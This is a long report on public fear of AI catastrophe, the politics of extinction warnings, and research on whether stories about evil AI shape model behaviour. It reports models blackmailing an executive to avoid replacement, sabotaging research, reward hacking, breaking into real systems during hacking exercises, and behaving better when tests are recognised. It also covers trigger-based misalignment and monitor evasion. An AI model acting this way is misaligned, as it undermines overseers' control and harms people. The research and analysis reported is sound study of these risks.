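| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, 13–15 September |
| There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% | ABC News, October |
| The risk that AI will destroy humanity is significant, or destruction is almost certain | 37% | Politico |
| The risk is at least moderate | 63% | Politico |
| Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, published 30 September |

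Between about a sixth and three-quarters of Americans are afraid that AI will destroy humanity, depending on the question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) accurately describes the Politico poll, but only because the majority includes the 26 per cent who called the risk moderate. Saying that one is "concerned" about a potential threat is an even weaker answer, since a person can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

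The polls agree more closely on how people rank the risks. In the ABC News poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65 per cent a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 62 per cent a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Extinction ranked below all of these, and below growing economic inequality, at 54 per cent. Hoes and Gilardi found much the same order two years earlier.

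CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using AI to harm others. Quinnipiac's poll found the same difference.

In the Politico poll, 48 per cent supported a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue unabated. But very few people in the CBS News poll wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which is more than the share concerned about human survival, so at least some people wanted safety rules for other reasons.

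It is difficult to say how much the summer's incidents changed these opinions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an increase, based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. By then, an Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a warning about extinction, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development, so the poll measures the combined effect of the incidents and the warnings. To separate the two, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question before July, in August and again in September.

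Films are unlikely to explain an increase over a few months, because *The Terminator* was just as famous in the spring as in the autumn. They also don't explain the longer trend very well. Americans already knew the killer-robot films in the spring of 2020, when Nader and colleagues found that 49 per cent were optimistic about the future of AI and only 20 per cent were pessimistic. In October 2026, 57 per cent told ABC News that AI was bad for society. The surveys used different questions and methods, so the size of the change is uncertain.

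Political party may matter too. In the ABC News poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. YouGov found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Democrats and Republicans have presumably seen many of the same films. Republicans have also heard President Trump call the warnings a "hoax", although people who already doubted the danger may have been more willing to agree with him. But the same share of each party, 17 per cent, told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

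### Which story are people afraid of?

None of these surveys and experiments compared the effects of narrow-goal and revolt stories, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison. Hoes and Gilardi treat existential risk as one category. The CBS News question about models that "act on their own" sounds like a revolt, but it would also cover the agent that cancelled a stranger's Pilates booking. The weapons in Carpenter and Young's experiment may not fit either story, because a weapon that kills people may be doing what its makers intended.

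The students in Budapest mostly described revolts. The themes that Vicsek and Pinter list include uprising and machine dictatorship, but not a machine that takes a harmless task too far. That story did come up in the focus groups that Nader and colleagues held at the University of Texas at Austin before their survey. After watching clips from *Terminator 2*, only one participant thought doomsday was realistic, and this person said it would be nothing like the films. The participant described an AI, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, that would destroy the world by accident while "trying to optimize some product". The groups included computer science students, who were more likely than most people to have come across the idea.

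The difference affects what would reassure people. Someone who fears a revolt may feel better on hearing that AI systems have no feelings or resentment, but this doesn't address the narrow-goal story. If most people have the revolt in mind, surveys showing widespread fear of AI aren't evidence that many people accept the technical argument, and the fear might disappear for reasons unrelated to that argument.

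Researchers could test this by giving people one of three short stories: a disaster caused by a resentful machine, the same disaster caused by a machine pursuing an ordinary task, or a story about something else. They could then ask readers what they expected from AI, how worried they were and which laws they would support, and repeat the questions a month later. They could also ask each group what would make them less worried.

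## What do catastrophe stories do in politics, and who gains from them?

A story about AI can change the law without frightening most of the public, if a few people in the right institutions take it up. Researchers who study sociotechnical imaginaries therefore ask who states a vision, which institutions adopt it, and which remedies it makes seem natural. For example, people will probably think of treaties and inspectors if they see AI as a kind of nuclear weapon, and of recalls and lawsuits if they see it as a faulty product.

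### Three visions and their remedies

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a text by MIRI with Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI does now. They examined each text's picture of the future, its view of society, the role it gives to science and technology, and how far its authors believe people can still change course.

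| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control AI | Unlimited growth and abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Society | Everyone loses in the end, including whoever builds the AI | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Elites hold too much power and should share it |
| Science and technology | Capable of great progress, but could escape human control | Able to solve any material problem | Never neutral, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
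| What people can do | Agree on a global "off switch" while there is time | Let markets work | Organise from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each text proposes. This leaves little room for trying a policy and correcting it. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have regulators watch what AI systems do in practice and adjust the rules as they learn.

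They see the same way of thinking in government. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold for regulation at $10^{26}$ operations of computation used to train a model. President Trump's 2025 order described AI as a race that the United States had to win.

This part of their argument is less convincing. A regulator needs some way to decide which systems to check first, and may choose a computing threshold because it is easy to measure, whatever the regulator believes about the future. A law can also resemble a manifesto because both responded to the same events. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or something else, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

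They also cite a reason a government might keep a vision it has adopted. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. The governments then had to keep their promises and show returns on investments made on that basis. Their visions were mostly of opportunity, but a government that has founded an institute to prevent a catastrophe may find it similarly hard to change its mind.

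### From one sentence to a speech

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

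The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the organisers wanted signatories to see how many others shared them. The sentence they signed contains no story. It doesn't mention a machine, a goal or a way for anyone to die, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about those things to sign. It doesn't propose a remedy either, though the comparison with nuclear war suggests one. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, referred to the scientists who built the atomic bomb and called for global action.

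On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament. She then said there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology (von der Leyen, 2023). Her three main proposals were that the Parliament and the member states adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, that the world set up a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and that Europe open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models.

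The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the warning can't have inspired it. Giving start-ups more computing power is a strange response to a risk of extinction, since it would help them build more capable AI. Only the scientific panel looks much like an answer to the warning, and von der Leyen wanted it to study AI's benefits too. She quoted the warning within four months of its publication, but mostly to support things the Commission already wanted to do.

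Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) see more influence than this. They point out that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the groups writing the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the world, and the Commission could have wanted him without sharing his fears. Their better example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable. The Center for AI Safety, which had issued the warning, also helped to draft the bill, but the governor of California vetoed it.

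Bareis and colleagues also argue that concern about extinction reached American policymaking through Elon Musk's alliance with Trump and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance. This is hard to accept, because Andreessen treats such concern as an enemy of progress in his manifesto, and Trump has since refused to slow AI down.

### The calls to slow down

The next appeals did name a remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures and described the letter as building on earlier ones, including the Center's own.

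On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The request had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wanted to be able to slow the research if it became necessary, but they weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

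Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

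Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he writes that slowing down made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He has evidently accepted the warning for years while changing his mind about the remedy. He is the main link between the statement and his essay, which bases its case on newer events.

Amodei includes a short scenario of his own, in which a similar swarm of agents takes over the entire internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He worries this could happen within 6 to 12 months. The attack on Hugging Face is well documented, but the forecast is his judgement. By September 2027, people will know whether AI has become that capable or whether he was too pessimistic.

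On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei also wanted federal law to require risk assessments before each new model is trained, and to let a regulator block dangerous models. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

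According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already keeps a newly trained frontier model away from most research on its successors for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Governments had adopted none of this by early December. Trump answered in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would go much further than Amodei. Until a federal review process exists, they would pause work on any system trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. They would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee after the Democrats won control of Congress in November.

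### Are the warnings advertisements?

On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop this suspicion in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that predictions of doom and promises of paradise both make AI products look impressive, because both assume that the technology is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.

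Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such claims could keep attracting money for years. Hype about a product ends when people try the product and are disappointed. "Deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation at an undefined future date, so nobody can check it now. It relies on what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that people take seriously because scientists and engineers describe them. Venture capitalists can then present a risky investment as a duty to protect humanity.

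In a September 2026 Associated Press article carried by ABC News, the researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade said that doomsday arguments tempt AI companies because they help to recruit "certain types of folks".

Amodei had commercial interests when he called for slower AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It did so on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount ever according to UA.News. Limiting every company's pace could help whichever one is ahead. Amodei writes that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.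 This exaggerated something Amodei had partly said.

But a motive for making a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. Smoke alarm companies have a reason to talk about fires, and fires are still a real danger. The process Belsunces Gonçalves describes would attract investors whether or not the danger was real, so it isn't evidence either way. His complaint that nobody can check the claims applies more to the 2023 statement, which has no date, than to Amodei's forecast.

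Many people who warn of AI catastrophe have no AI product to sell. The signatories in 2023 included university computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders did not sign, although their company would presumably have gained as much as its rivals from a reputation for building something dangerous. Professors can gain attention and grants from a warning, and a climate scientist's signature is weak evidence about machine learning, but marketing doesn't explain why all these people signed.

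Anthropic's delay is another reason to doubt that the warnings are only talk. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing his own company's sacrifice, and he admits that smaller-scale research continued, but a company that only wanted to look powerful could have published the essay and kept training.

Investors don't seem to think slower development is good for business either. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 per cent in one day after the midterm elections, as investors worried that Democrats would restrict data centres. They were reacting to possible laws rather than to a warning, but the fall suggests that the industry as a whole could lose a lot of money if politicians acted on what its leaders say.

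Karpf allows that Amodei may be sincere, but objects that an industry shouldn't regulate itself, even if every word of the essay were true. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead about the regulator. He complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it, and called the plan "Skynet with a press office". He also thought that rules written for companies with many lawyers would keep new companies out. Both objections are about who should hold power, and suspicion of hype makes that question more pressing but doesn't settle it.

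### Do the warnings draw attention from present harms?

Some critics accept that the warnings are sincere but think they divert money and legislation from more important problems. Bareis and colleagues cite scholars who would rather address the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Bareis and colleagues think regulators need to know whether extinction is a plausible future or one of the "wishful worries", another scholar's term for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

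Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract individual readers and found little sign that they do. There is much less evidence about whether the warnings distract institutions. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of technology companies. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the reviewers deliberately excluded papers on other subjects, so their result can't show that AI research as a whole neglects present harms.

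The institutions that Oldenburg and Papyshev describe seem to have remained concerned with both catastrophe and present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars of present harms with informing the AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute studies loss of control as well as misuse, bias and the resilience of society. The organisers of the extinction statement said in their press release that AI's existing harms also had to be addressed.

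American voters don't seem to have forgotten ordinary problems either. Landes reports that they voted on about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones. People were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

These examples count against the idea that warnings of extinction push everything else aside, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. A regulator could employ people to study bias and still employ fewer than it would have without the extinction statement. Finding out would require comparing budgets, staff and hearings from before and after May 2023, preferably in several countries, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Some remedies would also serve both causes. For example, an independent evaluator inside an AI company could report a biased model as well as one that breaks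 into other people's computers.

### Have lawmakers watched too many films?

Another complaint is that films push politicians towards unnecessary rules. According to this argument, decades of films about murderous computers have taught people to expect the worst from AI, so they favour remedies that are themselves harmful. A temporary pause may be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer the status quo. A licensing system may discourage new ideas and make companies less competitive.

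Those costs are possible whether or not films have influenced lawmakers. The claim about films has less support. Carpenter and Young found little sign that science fiction drove American opposition to autonomous weapons. Von der Leyen justified her proposals by quoting experts, and Amodei's essay is about a real incident. Politicians may still be influenced by films without saying so or knowing it.

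*WarGames* is the best-known case of a film affecting policy. As the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his most senior general whether anyone could break into the military's computers like that. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

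The film was implausible, but it led Reagan to ask a good question, and he had experts who could check the answer. The remedy was more controversial, because the directive gave the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, a large role in protecting civilian computers. Congress cut back that role in 1987. Lawmakers who get a question from a film should check the facts before choosing a remedy, as they should with any other question.

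### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a rival vision in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect it to change the economy over decades. After someone invents a better method, developers still have to build useful products with it, and hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise their work around those products, slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

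They apply this to the paperclip maximiser. An AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it control of something important. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail at that stage, and its makers would switch it off and redesign it.

This vision leads Narayanan and Kapoor to different remedies. They want governments to make society resilient to accidents and misuse from many sources. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may think resilience is hopelessly inadequate, while Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against an unlikely danger could make people less safe.

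The events of 2026 count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption protects people from an AI that can do harm only after a hospital or a bank buys it, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had also seen earlier warning signs and restarted the tests anyway, so an early failure doesn't always lead to a redesign. But OpenAI eventually stopped using the model, and the damage was small. The larger disagreement is about whether AI will soon speed up its own development as much as Amodei expects. If it does, there may be much less time for the gradual correction that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on.

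Their vision isn't clearly an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense, because institutions have to adopt a vision for it to count as one. But the people who voted on data centres were already treating AI much like any other noisy industry that uses a lot of electricity.

### The stories nobody tells

Campaigners against AI risk also complain about films. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI "had a Terminator in it". She objects that real systems are not malevolent. Readers who see a picture of Skynet think the campaigners fear a revolt, which makes the campaigners easier to mock and hides their argument about badly chosen goals.

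The campaigners are partly responsible for this. In its open letter of March 2023, the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Musk, one of the institute's advisers, had compared building AI to summoning a demon. An editor illustrating either phrase could reasonably choose a picture of a killer robot.

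The institute has since paid for more hopeful fiction. It has run a competition in which teams imagined friendly futures with AI, and helped with another for television scripts. One winning script was about a murder in a town where AI serves everyone's needs equally. These competitions may produce better stories, but there is no good evidence yet that such stories change what voters or politicians want.

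Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asking which stories about AI were missing. The scholars thought the familiar stories went to extremes, with AI either solving every problem or taking over. They wanted more stories about everyday uses, such as gardening, care for the elderly and food supplies, and about who benefits from AI and who suffers discrimination. They thought these stories were scarce because they attract less attention and so earn less advertising money. People who study AI may notice different gaps from everyone else.

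Their suggestions would cover outcomes between paradise and extinction, but they include little about the people who run AI companies. A lawmaker might learn more from the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed than from *The Terminator*, though those warnings would be hard to market as a film.

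## Can stories about dangerous AI make AI systems behave dangerously?

Companies train language models on much of the public internet, including plot summaries of *The Terminator*, arguments about paperclip-maximizing AI and research papers on deceptive machines. Some researchers worry that models learn from this text how an AI usually behaves, and then behave that way.

### How a model could learn the part

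During pretraining, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. For example, it has to predict what a detective in a murder mystery would say next, or what an AI assistant in a story would do. Post-training then teaches the model to act as a helpful assistant, but this training can't cover every situation. In situations it doesn't cover, the model may fall back on what AIs tend to do in its pretraining text.

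A model can apply a general statement to itself without seeing an example. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes an experiment that showed this. Researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

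In March 2025, Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorems about power-seeking, called this danger "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a post under his LessWrong username, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He had noticed that models often misbehave in just the ways people had predicted online. Those people may have been right, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause it.

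The clearest case in a commercial model involves research rather than fiction. While Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments, probably because its training data included transcripts of those experiments. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment that made many people wonder whether models were copying films. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI that handles email at an invented company. In the main version, Alex had the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace Alex with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per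 cent of runs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with the same prompt.

Anthropic had written the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to protect the goal. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, for example, and nobody could reach his boss in time. Models generally preferred ethical methods when these were available, and Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over its goal, no model misbehaved.

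The drama was deliberate. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's researchers later came to think that the drama had also affected the models.

### What Anthropic concluded

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in post-training, rather than accidental rewards for such behaviour. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so it gave the model little guidance for situations in which it had access to email and had to decide by itself what to do. They think that Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and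 did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

In a related test, an AI has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was high in both cases. Safety training seems to have shaped a character called Claude, and a model told it is somebody else loses part of the benefit. This result supports the idea of a fallback character but doesn't show which texts that character came from.

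The researchers then tried to improve the fallback. They used AI to write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, a document describing the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A model trained on these stories after pretraining, but before ordinary chat training, misbehaved significantly less. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Some of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

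The models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they could not have learned about it from the news. The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations from science fiction. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. Testing it would require removing the fiction from the pretraining text, retraining the model and repeating the blackmail test. Good stories could improve the model's behavior even if bad ones hadn't caused the problem.

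Training without stories also worked very well. In one set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations was as effective as 85 million tokens of practice on dilemmas like those in the test. That practice had reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent.

Many news reports presented the guess as a finding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) said the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), gave fictional stories online as the reason. But Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the words "most likely".

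Anthropic contributed to the confusion by writing on X that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That sounds more certain than the research, and "internet text" could also include news reports, forum posts and Anthropic's own papers, not just fiction. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter summary for the public, is more careful. It attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model and to post-training that failed to discourage it, without singling out science fiction. The headlines also made Anthropic look better than its researchers' account did, because blaming internet stories about evil robots draws attention away from the gap in the company's own safety training.

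A result from 2025 does not settle whether Claude was acting out a drama when it blackmailed people. When Anthropic asked it to decide first whether the situation was a test, it misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real. If it blackmailed people because it thought it was in a story, one might expect it to misbehave more when it said the situation was a test. But characters in a story usually believe that their situation is real, and a model that recognises a test may have learned to behave well in tests.

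By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test. A perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because developers can train a model to pass a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, and later Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while attempting capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

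### Changing what the model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining text itself. They call their work the first controlled study of self-fulfilling misalignment. The team, based mostly at Geodesic Research in Cambridge, trained four language models on about 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial models. They differed in what their training text said about AI:

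- The first learned from ordinary web text.
- The second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with negative mentions of other intelligent non-human beings. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the documents or other data used in the main stage of pretraining.
- The third learned from ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that choose a harmful action. These made up about 1 per cent of the total, or roughly as much text as 40,000 novels.
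- The fourth learned from ordinary text plus the same amount about AIs that consider a harmful action and choose a good one.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, would help an AI achieve many different goals. In a question based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

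The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect carried over to new situations. They tested the models again after post-training, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Questions covered by the invented documents | Held-out questions | Covered questions after post-training |
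|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. Filtering also helped. The negative documents made the model slightly worse on the situations they described and no worse on the others.

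A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the model trained on ordinary text, which scored near that, was close to having no preference. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which pulls a score towards 50 per cent, though this tendency was modest for most versions of the prompt. Some of the difference between 45 and 31 per cent may therefore come from how well each model handled the questions rather than from anything it had learned about AI.

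### A surprise after post-training

After all four models went through the same post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The extra documents had apparently reduced misaligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it, but they haven't confirmed this.

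The timing of the documents changed the result. When the researchers added negative documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 74 per cent of the time before post-training and 43 per cent afterwards, both well above the rates for the model trained on ordinary text. So negative text can do lasting harm in some conditions and apparently help in others, and nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

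The experiment is the best evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves, but it has several weaknesses:

- Choosing between two written answers is much simpler than running a company's email, and these models were too weak for a realistic test of that kind.
- The researchers trained only one model on each mixture of text, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.
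- Their post-training left out the reinforcement learning on difficult problems that leading companies now use.
- The positive documents closely resembled the test. Even the held-out questions came from writing about AI safety and had the same format.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news, research and novels about AI together, and the invented documents ranged from research papers and textbook chapters to film plots. Any effect might have come entirely from the non-fiction. To find out, researchers would have to remove only the fiction about AI from one model's training text and only the non-fiction about AI from another's.

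Tice and colleagues tried adding positive fiction by itself, using public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the targeted documents, perhaps because most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, or because a story about a loyal companion doesn't teach a small model much about shutdown. Anthropic had better results with stories, but it wrote them to illustrate its constitution and used more capable models. If fiction about good AI has only a weak effect on small models, fiction about bad AI might too, although nobody has tested that directly.

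### Does post-training matter more?

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to the claim that scenarios like *AI 2027* could cause the disasters they describe. The group argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though its training text contained many depictions of sinister robots. It also seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which is rare among fictional robots.

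AI Futures Project also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that Claude often engages in reward hacking. The model became more likely to reward hack, but nearly all of the effect disappeared after any post-training that addressed its behaviour. The group concludes that a prophecy can fulfil itself only if it is very prominent in the training data and later training does little to counteract it.

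This is a good argument about situations that post-training covers, but Kutasov and colleagues are concerned with situations it doesn't cover. A reader raised the same objection in a comment on AI Futures Project's article, saying the group was too dismissive of the idea that an AI far from its post-training falls back on characters it learned earlier. The group also wrote the article when Claude 4 was current, and in later results pretraining had more influence than the group expected. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the four main models still differed by up to 25 percentage points after identical post-training.

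AI Futures Project's other prediction, which is harder to dismiss, is that companies will use a growing share of their computing power to train models to solve hard problems. This training could teach the models to pursue success by any means, whatever they have read. Tice and colleagues found that positive documents did not protect models against a related problem, in which training on narrowly unsafe examples makes a model misaligned much more generally.

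### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

If text about dangerous AI does make models worse, companies could remove it from their training data. Everyone would still be free to write what they like, but the remedy would be crude. Transformer points out that its own article on the subject would have to be removed. A model trained without any text about AI risk would be poor at helping students, journalists or legislators understand it. Companies would also be deciding which criticism of their products to exclude from the training data. In the only experiment that compared the two methods, filtering was much less effective than adding positive documents.

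Narrower filters would have fewer drawbacks. Alek Westover of Redwood Research wants companies to remove discussions of the security measures they use on their own models. A model trying to get round those measures would then have to work out how they operate, and might make a mistake that let people catch it. Another proposal is to keep the troubling stories but label them as bad during training. According to Transformer, a filter has to catch roughly 90 per cent of the harmful examples to be useful, whereas a model might learn from labelled examples to recognise unlabelled ones.

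Adding better stories does the least damage to public debate, since a company can put them in its training data without asking anyone else to read them. Filling the public internet with cheerful robot stories, as some people have proposed, would be more of a nuisance. The loss of general ability also seems fairly small, as the models given positive documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests.

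The main risk of adding good examples is that they could hide a problem. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a model that Evans trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt wasn't about food. Evans mixed good and bad examples in a later stage of training, so his result may not apply to pretraining. But it is a reason to test a model in situations that resemble the bad stories as well as in ordinary ones.

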